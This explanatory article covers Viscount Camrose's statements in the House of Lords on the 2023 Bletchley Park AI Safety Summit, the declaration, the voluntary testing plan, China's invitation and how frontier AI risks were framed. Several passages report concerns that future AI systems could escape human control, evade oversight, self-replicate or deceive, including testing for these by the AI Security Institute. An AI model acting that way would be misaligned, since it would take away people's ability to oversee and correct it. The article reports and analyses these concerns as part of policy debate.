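# Viscount Camrose's statements to the House of Lords on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

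## The minister, the summit and the parliamentary record

Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, was the United Kingdom's minister for artificial intelligence when the government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site north of London. From June to December of that year, he answered for the summit in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. The summit was about frontier AI, the government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones then available. Its two main texts were the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on risk and cooperation agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, and a plan for testing new models, backed by a smaller group of governments and ten companies.

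### Camrose's office

Camrose was a Conservative and an "excepted" hereditary peer, holding one of the 92 places Parliament kept for hereditary peers when it removed the rest in 1999. In March 2023 he joined the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest rank of minister. The transcript of the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023) lists him as Minister for AI and Intellectual Property.

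By convention, ministers speak only in their own house. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, and Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, both sat in the Commons, so the department needed somebody to answer for it in the Lords. Peers also address their questions to "His Majesty's Government" rather than to a particular department, so whoever replies answers for the whole government. On 4 December 2023, in an exchange about AI legislation, Baroness Goldie asked Camrose for an assurance about the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy. According to Hansard (2023), the official report of debates, he replied that his role had "very little oversight of that" and offered to find out. Six weeks earlier, Lord Patel had asked him about a contract for collecting NHS data (Hansard, 2023).

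After the Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election, Camrose moved to the opposition front bench, where he spoke on science, innovation and technology.

### The summit and its guests

The government published five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023. Camrose put them on the Lords record two weeks later in a written ministerial statement, which is a government announcement that nobody reads out or debates. As the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) sets them out, they were:

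1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
2. a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
4. areas for joint safety research, including ways to evaluate what models can do and new standards
5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

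According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people attended, including ministers and heads of government, company executives, academics and representatives of civil society. The countries represented included all of the G7, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. On the first day, participants held open discussions about risks and who should do what about them. On the second, world leaders and their deputies met the leading developers and some civil society groups, and the countries present agreed to support a State of the Science report, an international review of frontier AI's capabilities and risks to be chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one a year later.

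Peers worried about the guest list well before the government had drawn it up. On 26 June the Archbishop of York asked whether civil society would be invited, since he had the impression that the summit was for business leaders. Camrose replied that the government had not yet settled the attendees and agenda but that it would have "a broad church" (Hansard, 2023). He turned out to be right about civil society, but MPs still complained to Donelan about other absences a week after the summit, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party said the government seemed to have worked to keep the devolved administrations out. Donelan answered that AI was not a devolved matter and that the UK government had represented Scotland. Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked why the creative industries had no place. She replied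 that a two-day meeting on frontier AI could not include everybody, and pointed to the round tables that ministers had held with the sector beforehand.

### What the Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to

The UK Government published the agreed text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Much of it describes what frontier AI is, why it may be dangerous and why the dangers cross borders. The undertakings that follow are fairly modest. The governments "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, and to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on them through existing international bodies and future summits. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, updated as capabilities grow, and for each country to develop its own risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate". They acknowledge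 that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. They also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to keep up an inclusive global dialogue. The text comes closest to setting a deadline when it says the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024.

The declaration is not a treaty. It creates no regulator or inspectorate, sets no level of capability at which a government must step in, and obliges no country to pass a law. No company is a party to it. The governments affirm that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and they "encourage" but do not require developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

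Ministers were not always careful when describing what the countries had agreed to in the declaration. Donelan told the Commons that they had "agreed to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". Those verbs appear in the declaration, but they describe plans that the governments encourage "all relevant actors" to be transparent about. Donelan presented this encouragement as something the countries had agreed to do. Camrose was closer to the text in his written account to peers, where he correctly said that the countries had committed to further collaboration on a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of the risks.

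### The testing plan

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), dated 2 November, is subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes". It is the host's record of what a group of governments and companies acknowledged in a meeting, not a contract between them.

Ten countries and the European Union took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China and seventeen other countries that had agreed to the declaration the day before were not among the backers, nor was any Chinese company.

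The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. Developers remain responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognise an "increasing role" in ensuring that someone outside the company also evaluates frontier models built in their own countries, under their own laws. These tests "should" look for harmful capabilities before and after deployment. The governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public capacity for testing, and "plan to" share results with other countries where a company will deploy the model, when it is safe and appropriate. The UK's contribution was the AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in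 2024.

None of this is binding. In the statement, no company promises to hand over a model before release, no government takes the power to demand one, and there are no consequences if a model does badly. Seven of the leading American developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that their models would undergo outside testing before release, so the idea was not new to the companies. The plan added an acknowledgement by governments from several continents that they, too, have a role in ensuring such testing happens. That has some value, but how much depends entirely on what the companies then chose to do.

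Official descriptions of the testing statement went beyond its wording. A UK Government (2023) press release issued the same day quoted Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, calling it "a historic agreement". According to the chair's summary of the whole summit, countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release, and the companies had also agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of those models. The testing statement does not include this second undertaking. By 9 November Donelan was telling MPs that the government had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment" and that this was "truly a game changer".

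Other participants were less enthusiastic. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, whose government backed the plan, said in the British press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". According to the UK Government's summary, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. Matt Rodda, replying to Donelan for Labour, asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, and she did not name a mechanism for dealing with that.

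### When Camrose spoke to peers

Parliament was not sitting during the summit. The old session had ended on 26 October, and the King opened the new one on 7 November (Hansard, 2023). Camrose's first exchange with peers after the summit came on 14 November, twelve days after it closed. In the meantime he had put one document on the record, written statement HLWS22, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023).

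The table lists the occasions on which he referred to the summit. Two are minor. On 6 September he included one sentence about the coming event in his closing speech in a debate on the pandemic and digital life, recorded in Hansard's *Beyond Digital (COVID-19 Committee Report)* (2023). On 19 September he made the written statement that set out the summit's objectives.

| Date in 2023 | Form | Subject | Place of the summit in it | Record |
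|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Oral question from Lord Harries of Pentregarth | A global agreement on advanced AI | Plans, China and the guest list | Hansard |
| 24 July | Reply to Lord Ravensdale's debate | Advanced AI | Purpose of the summit, near the end | Hansard |
| 6 September | Reply to a debate in Grand Committee | Digital life after Covid-19 | One sentence | Hansard |
| 19 September | Written statement HLWS1036 | AI policy | The five objectives | UK Parliament |
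| 24 October | Oral question from Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate | Existing AI regulation | Several mentions of "next week" | Hansard |
| 9 November | Written statement HLWS22 | Outcomes of the summit | The whole text | UK Parliament |
| 14 November | Oral question from Lord Bassam of Brighton | A British equivalent of the US executive order on AI | The State of the Science report | Hansard |
| 14 November | Opening speech, King's Speech debate | The government's programme | Two sentences | Hansard |
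| 28 November | Evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee | Large language models | The AI Safety Institute and the next summit | Communications and Digital Select Committee |
| 4 December | Oral question from Lord Browne of Ladyton | Timing of AI legislation | Thanks for a colleague's congratulations | Hansard |

The table contains different kinds of evidence. A minister comes to an oral question with a prepared first answer, then takes about ten minutes of follow-up questions without knowing them in advance, so the later replies are the best guide to how Camrose himself put things. In committee, the questioning lasted longer and members could press a point, but two officials beside him answered some of the questions. The last entry is weaker evidence about the summit because, although Lord Browne framed his question as "further to the Bletchley Declaration", the exchange was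 almost entirely about domestic law, deepfakes and elections.

Camrose opened the King's Speech debate by outlining the government's bills on competition, data, media and football, and included two sentences on AI safety. He said that Britain was investing more than any other country in the safe development and deployment of AI through the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. He also said that the country's leadership had been "on full display" at the summit, which had agreed "the historic Bletchley declaration". He described the taskforce as "soon to be" the institute, although the government had announced the institute's launch on 2 November. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who followed for Labour, called the summit a welcome initiative but complained about the prime minister's "cosy fireside chat with Elon Musk" and his refusal to hurry on regulation. Camrose did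 not reply to her. Another minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, closed the debate that evening and told peers that the government would take account of the summit in its forthcoming response to the consultation on its AI regulation White Paper, the March 2023 policy paper that left AI to existing regulators.

### Whose words are in HLWS22

In HLWS22, by far his fullest account of the summit to the Lords, Camrose says in the first line that he is repeating a statement Paul Scully made in the Commons the same day. Apart from that line, the wording is the same as in the Commons original, HCWS21 (the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The "I" who is "proud to share what the UK has achieved" and "was pleased to announce" an £80 million programme for AI in Africa is therefore Scully.

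It is doubtful that even Scully wrote the statement himself. Several passages match the chair's summary of 2 November almost word for word, including the sentence on the risks participants found most pressing and the one on what countries and companies had agreed about testing. Officials most likely reused the summit text a week later. Camrose did adopt the statement as the government's position by placing it on the Lords record, so it is fair to hold him to it as a minister. But we can learn very little from it about which points he would have stressed himself, and because it was a written statement, no peer could question him about it at the time.

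Donelan's oral statement in the Commons, also on 9 November, was a third, separate statement, more triumphant in tone and followed by questions from MPs. The Lords often takes such a statement a day or more later, with the Lords minister answering questions on it. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a listing of Camrose's business, has no such item between 24 October and 14 November. On 14 November, peers questioned him about AI during Lord Bassam's question on American regulation.

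## How he described the risks of frontier AI

Camrose gave the Lords his longest list of frontier risks in HLWS22, in the department's words rather than his own. According to the UK Parliament text, people at the summit found three dangers "particularly pressing": misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability. Loss of control means that an advanced AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop. The statement gives no examples of the three dangers and doesn't explain why they were put first.

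### What the three risks meant at the summit

The examples are in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which collects the chairs' summaries of eight round tables from the first day. The government published it as host of the summit, not as a statement of its own policy.

François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, chaired the discussion of misuse. His group concluded that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and its equivalents already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. They expected the danger to grow as models became more accurate and easier to obtain.

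The group on leaps in capability, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought that future systems would very likely continue to surprise people, including their developers. It gave the example of a model connected to other software, where there are so many possible combinations that it is hard to predict before release what the model will be able to do. The group was also worried about open-access models, which anybody can download, because a developer cannot withdraw one if a dangerous ability is discovered later.

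Josephine Teo of Singapore and her group were more guarded about loss of control. They thought the systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control because those systems needed human prompts, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. Future models would probably improve in all these respects and, without adequate supervision, might consider actions that their developers neither foresaw nor wanted. The group agreed that current models posed no existential risk to humanity. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human control, but they thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

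HLWS22 omits nearly all of this. A peer who read only the statement would have learned that loss of control was pressing, but not that the people who discussed it doubted whether it could happen, or that they thought tighter restrictions, or even a pause in some frontier development, might be suitable in the near term. These omissions make the danger look more settled, and the remedies under discussion milder, than they were.

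### Frontier risks and present harms

HLWS22 lists disinformation and the amplification of existing inequalities under "wider societal issues" that attendees also discussed. According to the statement, participants differed on which risks to prioritise but noted that addressing frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" from addressing existing harms. The AI Safety Institute's work, described later in the statement, would range from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

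The round-table summaries mostly support this. A group on national policy, chaired by Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, wanted governments to address both existing and emerging risks. It listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms together. Another group, led by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted scientists to understand the existing risks of current models. None of the eight groups concluded that work on one kind of risk had to wait for work on the other.

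The statement's phrase "wider societal issues" understates how strongly some participants felt. The group on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

Two tasks can be "not mutually exclusive" and still compete for the same money and staff, which is why some people fear that frontier risks will crowd out the rest. McLean's group described the number of people designing and evaluating AI as "tiny". On 28 November Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the AI Safety Institute would have about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all. Baroness Harding of Winscombe then asked about the budget of the central AI risk function, the team in his department that watched for AI risks of every kind. Lizzie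 Greenhalgh, one of the officials beside him, did not know it. The witnesses therefore could not show peers how the government had divided its effort, though this doesn't prove that it neglected other risks, since the institute also planned to look at societal harms such as manipulation.

Except when repeating a colleague's statement, Camrose was often more concrete about present harms than about frontier ones. In his speech of 24 July, the first risks he listed were biased data and the false answers that chatbots produce when their training data has gaps. He also expected disruption to jobs, although he cited a World Economic Forum report in which 50% of organisations expected AI to create job growth and 25% expected losses. On 24 October, Viscount Colville of Culross asked whether the government should ban developers from making software that impersonates people, especially politicians.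 Camrose called the issue "extremely worrying and serious" and said that irresponsible use could put the whole political process at risk, according to Hansard. But he could see no way to ban the technology unilaterally, because people could develop it anywhere on earth. He offered Colville no remedy, though in July he had pointed to the Online Safety Bill, which would make platforms act against illegal disinformation produced by AI.

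### Lord Reid and Lord Fairfax

Camrose gave his plainest answer about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, on 26 June, four months before the summit. The transcript is on Parallel Parliament (2023), which republishes Hansard. Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate had just warned that fear might lead to overregulation. Lord Reid of Cardowan, a former Labour home secretary, disagreed, arguing that AI would "within a very short period" be more intelligent than human beings but would lack empathy, that anything without empathy is by definition psychopathic, and that it would achieve its ends by any means. He wanted an ethical framework for regulation before the technology advanced too far to control.

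"Opinions vary but the risk is there," Camrose replied. He added that if the world did not take due account of the risks, Reid's scenario "will become reality". Taken literally, that is the most alarming thing he told peers about AI in 2023, but he probably did not mean it as a forecast. He was answering without notice, the sentence before it is tangled, and he was arguing for international engagement rather than endorsing Reid's view of machines. He did not address the argument about empathy, which is incomplete. A machine without empathy is dangerous if it also has goals that conflict with people's and the means to pursue them, and Teo's group later judged that 2023's systems were poor at both planning and acting.

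A month later Camrose was more cautious. He was giving the closing speech in a long debate on advanced AI, and officials normally draft much of such speeches. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had used his five minutes to speak about human extinction. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) shows that Fairfax cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, for the prediction that AI might be able to disempower humanity within five to 20 years. He said that two decades of work had produced no consensus on how to control such systems, and he asked whether peers would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. The regulation he wanted included regular risk assessments, outside audits, mandatory public consultation and incident reporting.

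In his reply, also on Parallel Parliament (2023), Camrose gave superintelligence "putting humanity in danger" as an example of a risk that may be difficult to quantify. He said the government needed to consider such risks carefully and address them "where appropriate". He told Fairfax that new central functions proposed in the AI regulation White Paper would allow the government to identify, monitor and respond to AI risks, including existential ones. Near the end, he noted the pioneers' "stark warnings", "however uncertain they may be", about biosecurity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

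Camrose accepted in June and again in July that a catastrophe could happen, but he gave no probability or date of his own, and he did not tell Fairfax whether five to 20 years seemed reasonable to him. This was defensible, since Teo's group could not settle the matter either. But the phrase "however uncertain they may be" suggests only that the danger may be smaller than the pioneers think, when it may also be larger. Fairfax's aeroplane analogy is a good answer to this, because people can reasonably refuse to board without a precise figure for the risk.

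The government put £100 million into a taskforce, convened a summit and set up a body to test models. That was much more than most governments had done, but these steps were mainly ways of learning about the danger, and none of them forced a developer to do anything. Camrose also did not respond to most of the measures on Fairfax's list.

Even the specific promise to Fairfax looked weaker by November, when Camrose told the committee that the central risk function scanned for emerging risks "focused on where we are with today's technology". Teo's group had concluded that today's technology posed no existential risk. Greenhalgh then explained that the team considered all AI risks, and that the White Paper had promised a public risk register within about a year. The AI Safety Institute, which did not exist in July, had most likely taken on the extreme risks by then.

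### The concession on tone

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, began by asking Camrose whether the government's aim for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was to make Britain a hub for safety or to capitalise on the opportunities. She said the White Paper had stressed opportunity in March, and the emphasis had moved to safety and risk once the taskforce existed. Camrose thought this might be a false dichotomy. He said AI had to be safe and worthy of trust before people would adopt it, so safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation".

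Stowell accepted Camrose's point about the dichotomy and asked whether he would acknowledge a shift in emphasis. "I do acknowledge that," he said. He said the White Paper's tone, though not its content, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. Since then, he said, the summit and the institute had taken so much effort that much of what the government said was necessarily about safety. He wished it could talk about both "with equal emphasis".

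He conceded only the criticism of the White Paper's tone and defended its substance. But a government that founds an institute, commits £400 million to it and convenes an international summit has changed more than its tone, and he himself explained the shift by citing the institute and the summit. The argument about trust also suits everyday risks better than frontier ones. It explains why a hospital might refuse an unreliable diagnostic tool, but it does much less to address a system that customers like, adopt widely and only later find they cannot control.

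Stowell also raised the suggestion that ministers had created the taskforce because the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers, had failed to alert them to how fast the technology was developing. Camrose denied that this was why the government had disbanded the council. He said that its members' terms had ended and that a body built around quarterly meetings was too slow for AI.

The transcript of the evidence session on AI contains almost nothing about catastrophe. Across sixteen numbered questions, on subjects from computer chips to copyright, no member asked Camrose about extinction or loss of control. He did not raise either, though less than three weeks earlier he had told the Lords in writing that loss of control was pressing. He came closest to discussing catastrophe when Stowell asked about open-source models. He said the government would be "very much in favour" of open source if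 AI could be frozen in its current state, but he worried that models an order of magnitude more powerful might get into the wrong hands. This worry concerns misuse, the most familiar of the three risks in HLWS22.

### The speech of 8 January 2026

Camrose returned to the subject from the opposition front bench on 8 January 2026, in a short debate that Fairfax had secured. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had warned of future AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. Fairfax asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

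Camrose said in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) that when he took his first university course on AI in 1999, AGI was more of a thought experiment than a serious possibility. He treated the warnings from McCallum and others as evidence of the dangers, and as a reminder that the technology was moving "far faster than anyone has expected". He then listed three things that "we", presumably the Conservative front bench, considered essential to keeping frontier AI safe and controllable. One was a shared definition of AGI, and another was international co-ordination, because the hardware, data and skills behind any significant AI tool are spread across the globe. The last was alignment, which means making AI systems pursue human goals. He admitted that nobody knew what alignment meant in practice, how to translate it into technical rules or how to enforce them.

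A common definition of "AGI" would help because governments, companies and researchers use the term to mean very different things. Camrose pointed out that even the House of Lords Library had found it necessary to define it in its briefing for the debate. Fairfax's proposed ban would need a similar definition of superintelligence, since a state cannot enforce a ban on something it cannot identify. Camrose went further, saying that without a common definition, regulation "will always lag behind capability". But in June 2023 he had given Lord Bassam of Brighton a different reason for the lag, which a definition would not remove: legislation "must necessarily move more slowly than technology".

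Some oversight of frontier AI does not depend on the term AGI. On 3 February, Lord Leong, for the Labour government, told peers that the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested models for autonomous self-replication and deception (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A tester can look for either without deciding whether the model counts as AGI. Definitions have also been proposed. In a debate on 29 January, Lord Tarassenko described a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, which runs from AI equivalent to an unskilled person up to AI that outperforms everybody (Parallel Parliament, 2026). There is no agreed definition, however, and agreement may get harder to reach once a definition determines who has to obey a rule. When Leong replied for the government on 8 January, he answered Camrose's point about British leadership but not his point about definitions.

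The biggest change since 2023 is in how Camrose treated the warnings. He no longer qualified them with "however uncertain they may be", and he talked about control and alignment himself. In 2023, peers had heard about loss of control through Scully's statement, and an official, Sam Cannicott, had mentioned alignment to the committee.

Camrose also became more suspicious of developers' motives. In November 2023 the Bishop of Leeds suggested that the government might gain some control over the technology but not over the commercial drive behind it. Camrose replied that he would not call commercial motives the principal driver, and that the companies were working with the government in a spirit of openness. In 2026, after "somewhat unwillingly" quoting Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, he said that some nations and organisations had stronger incentives to move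 quickly than to move safely.

This is partly because he was in opposition and no longer had a policy to defend. But official assessments had also become starker. In 2023, Teo's group was unsure whether systems that escape control were possible. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute was warning that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Lord Hunt of Kings Heath read that passage to peers in the debate of 29 January.

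Camrose still gave no figure for the risk, and he neither supported nor rejected Fairfax's three demands. Lord Markham, speaking from the Conservative front bench on 29 January, said that serious and knowledgeable people talked about risks of 10% or so, which he called "pretty significant". He opposed a one-sided moratorium because he was even more worried about North Korea or al-Qaeda getting to superintelligence first.

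## International cooperation and China's participation

On 26 June 2023, four months before the summit and while its guest list was still open, Lord Harries of Pentregarth asked Camrose whether China had responded to Sunak's initiatives on AI. He also asked whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, might be a model for monitoring AI. According to the record on Parallel Parliament, Camrose replied that China ranked "number two in AI capabilities globally", so the government would not envisage excluding it from discussions of frontier risks. He added that Britain needed to take "full cognisance of the associated risks" in how it involved China, and would work out the best approach with its partners. He did not say what those risks were or whether China had responded, and he did not mention the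 IAEA.

### The argument for inviting China

Camrose explained himself more fully in two press interviews shortly before the summit. These took place outside Parliament, so no peer could follow up, and readers saw only the quotations the journalists chose. One is UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China*, from mid-October. The other, City A.M.'s *UK minister*, appeared in the week of the summit. Together with his answer to Harries, they give an argument with three premises:

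1. Frontier risks cross borders, so every country has an interest in managing them.
2. China is the world's second AI power, so a discussion without it would leave out too much of the technology.
3. Separate Chinese and Western approaches to safety would be more dangerous than a shared one.

Camrose told City A.M. that a world with "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and a different method everywhere else "would not be safe". He warned UKTN that excluding China risked a "bipolar world". He also said that the summit was about safety, and that Britain would not want to share technical advances "with anybody but our allies".

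### The objections

Hardly anybody disputed that the risks cross borders, but critics saw the Chinese state as one source of those risks. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that the government itself had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. The Independent reported that the government invited China to the summit despite the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, and UKTN noted that the researcher was suspected of spying for China.

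None of this refutes the premise. Governments have often negotiated with countries they distrusted about the weapons they feared most. Espionage is a reason to be careful about what visitors see, and Camrose's distinction between safety and innovation was meant to address that. The distinction is less clear than he suggested, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires knowing how to elicit that ability. But the summit was mostly general discussion, and China did not back the testing plan.

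Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him a week before the summit asking him to withdraw China's invitation. According to City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, she argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She cited the 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. This is a poor comparison because Huawei's equipment would have been in British infrastructure for years, whereas Chinese officials were only attending a two-day summit.

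Truss had a better point about compliance. "No reasonable person", she wrote, expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. If she was right, the two approaches to safety would remain after China signed, and the difference would be harder to see. China's rank in AI doesn't refute this, since it shows that China matters but not that talking to it will achieve anything. Sunak's defence was more careful than his minister's. Chatham House quoted him as saying there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers, which allows for the attempt to fail.

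Camrose was hopeful that countries would cooperate. He told UKTN that when risks might be extremely destructive for the species, "other considerations are largely put aside", and that he did not think anyone attending would hold back for fear of giving another country an advantage. There was already evidence against this. The United States had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and a day later Xi Jinping announced a rival Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed such measures. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted the invitation, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Four days later, Chatham House still thought China might pull out.

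Camrose also did not explain why two approaches would be unsafe. The most likely reason is that each side would relax its rules for fear of losing ground to the other if the other's were lighter. That would justify common minimum standards, but it would not require everyone to use one method. He accepted such a difference with Europe, telling the Lords committee in November that Britain and the EU had "slightly different philosophies" of regulation. In June he had told Lord Reid that the world needed a "single interoperable" regime, but that phrase is unclear because a single regime has one set of rules, while interoperable regimes have different rules that work together.

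The government formally answered the security objection on 17 October, when Paul Scully replied to a written question about what assessment the department had made of the invitation's effect on national security. In UK Parliament's *China* (2023), Scully said that Britain could not keep the public safe "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". He said the policy was to protect British institutions, align with partners and engage with China where that served the national interest. He did not describe any assessment, but argued that excluding China would be more dangerous than inviting it, which is plausible only if attending would affect what China did afterwards.

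The government invited China to discuss principles without giving up closer work with its allies. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that the AI Safety Institute had so far worked mainly with the United States and Singapore, because they had been ready to start immediately. He had also just launched guidelines on the cybersecurity of AI, which 23 agencies in 18 countries had agreed.

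### Lord Harries's inspectors

In June, Harries had proposed inspection, the usual remedy for doubts about compliance, and he returned to the idea on 24 July. In Hansard's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the time might come for a regulator, perhaps one like the IAEA, but for the moment he asked only that the government's AI taskforce have a clearer remit. In his closing speech, in Hansard (2023), Camrose offered him the same domestic risk-monitoring functions that he promised Lord Fairfax, and again did not address the IAEA.

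There are respectable reasons to doubt the comparison, although Camrose did not give them. In the debate of 29 January 2026, on Parallel Parliament, Lord Markham said that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and huge plants that other countries can observe, whereas superintelligent AI would be much easier to hide. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park had argued that governments could monitor and control the chips used by the most advanced systems, because they are made with a scarce supply of specialised machines and kept in massive data centres. Goldsmith's point is stronger for training the largest models, while Markham's is stronger for models that have already been trained and copied.

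An inspectorate would also have needed agreement on what to inspect, and there was none in 2023. Still, Camrose ignored the idea, and so made his case for a shared approach without explaining how one country would know whether another was following it.

### China in the statements of 9 November

China attended the summit and agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Donelan presented this as one of the summit's main achievements in her Commons statement a week later. She told MPs that China had attended, signed and agreed to long-term collaboration, each of which sceptics had said it would not do. She said that this alone "would have made the summit a watershed moment". She acknowledged "very real concerns" about the invitation but called it the right decision for the country, because a substantive conversation about AI was impossible without the leading AI nations. Greg Clark, the Conservative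 chair of the science committee, agreed that getting the United States, the EU and China behind one text was a considerable achievement (Hansard).

The claim about collaboration was generous, because the declaration requires very little of its signatories. The declaration is also a poor test of Truss's prediction, since a country that promises to keep talking can hardly break that promise unless it refuses to talk.

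HLWS22, which Camrose put before the Lords the same day, does not name China. It refers to "the world's leading powers" and to 28 governments representing "the current world leaders in AI development". Readers could work out who was meant, and the list of signatories was public. But although peers had asked about China in June, the statement does not cover its attendance, what it had agreed to, or why the government had thought the invitation worth the controversy. The wording was Scully's, so the omission is not evidence of Camrose's own view.

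When Viscount Camrose answered questions in the chamber on 14 November, he did not say whether Chinese companies had signed up to the testing agreements. Baroness Stowell asked him about this in committee two weeks later. "No," he said, "not with us, anyway", adding that he was not privy to the companies' arrangements with the Chinese government.

### Why Britain could not act alone

Camrose argued for international cooperation on AI throughout the autumn, and China was the hardest case for that argument. On 24 October Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate called cooperation with "the USA, China and the EU" vital and asked how British companies could be sure of selling in all those markets. Camrose agreed that countries' rules must work together. He listed the bodies through which Britain was pursuing this, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the UN, the G20 and the G7, and cited new agreements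 with the United States and Japan (Hansard (2023)). He did not mention China, which belongs to the UN and the G20, or any direct channel to Beijing.

Camrose used the same reasoning a few minutes later when he answered Viscount Colville on deepfakes. On 14 November Lord Knight of Weymouth asked whether the government might need to regulate data ownership across sectors. He said Elon Musk held sentiment data through Twitter, transport data through Tesla and communications data through his satellites. Camrose replied that it would be very difficult for any one country, "including the US", to pass a single law that dealt with this, which was why international work mattered so much (Hansard).

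The argument is strongest on Colville's question, because a British ban on making impersonation software would not have stopped a programmer in another country. Britain could often have enforced a law against publishing a fake of a British candidate.

It works less well for Knight's. A company that builds its systems abroad must still obey British law if it wants British customers. Camrose relied on this himself in the same exchange, after Lord Browne of Ladyton warned that British firms would follow American and European rules in order to sell there, leaving the country with "external regulation and none of our own". Camrose answered partly by listing the British laws that already applied to AI, including data protection and competition law, which bear directly on who may gather and combine data. Browne's warning also assumes, surely correctly, that a large market can influence companies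 beyond its borders.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe raised the same weakness in committee, this time over copyright. Camrose had said that strict rules in Britain would allow people to train their models elsewhere. She replied that the same argument could apply to any form of copyright infringement, and that clear law had proved necessary in other areas. He conceded that this was "an absolutely fair point" in principle, but said AI differed because it copied so much so quickly and because training could fairly easily move to another jurisdiction. Those differences are a reason to expect more evasion, but they do not show that a national rule would be useless, particularly against a company that wants to sell the finished model in Britain.

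### What became of the "broad church"

Five days before he promised the Archbishop of York a "broad church" at Bletchley, Camrose gave a written answer to a question about how the summit would include civil society, academics and "those who have experienced algorithmic harm". He said that academic and civil society organisations had expressed interest and that the government was exploring how best to represent them "and others" (Hansard). He made no specific promise about people harmed by algorithms.

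The government planned for about 100 participants. Camrose admitted to UKTN that Bletchley's size was a "downside" because it had forced the government to invite far fewer people than it would have liked, but he also thought the limit had brought "real focus and discipline". To make up for the limited numbers, ministers held meetings before the summit. At one of these, Camrose, Donelan and more than 100 business leaders discussed the summit with techUK, a trade association. He later told the committee that the ministerial team had held 100 such engagements.

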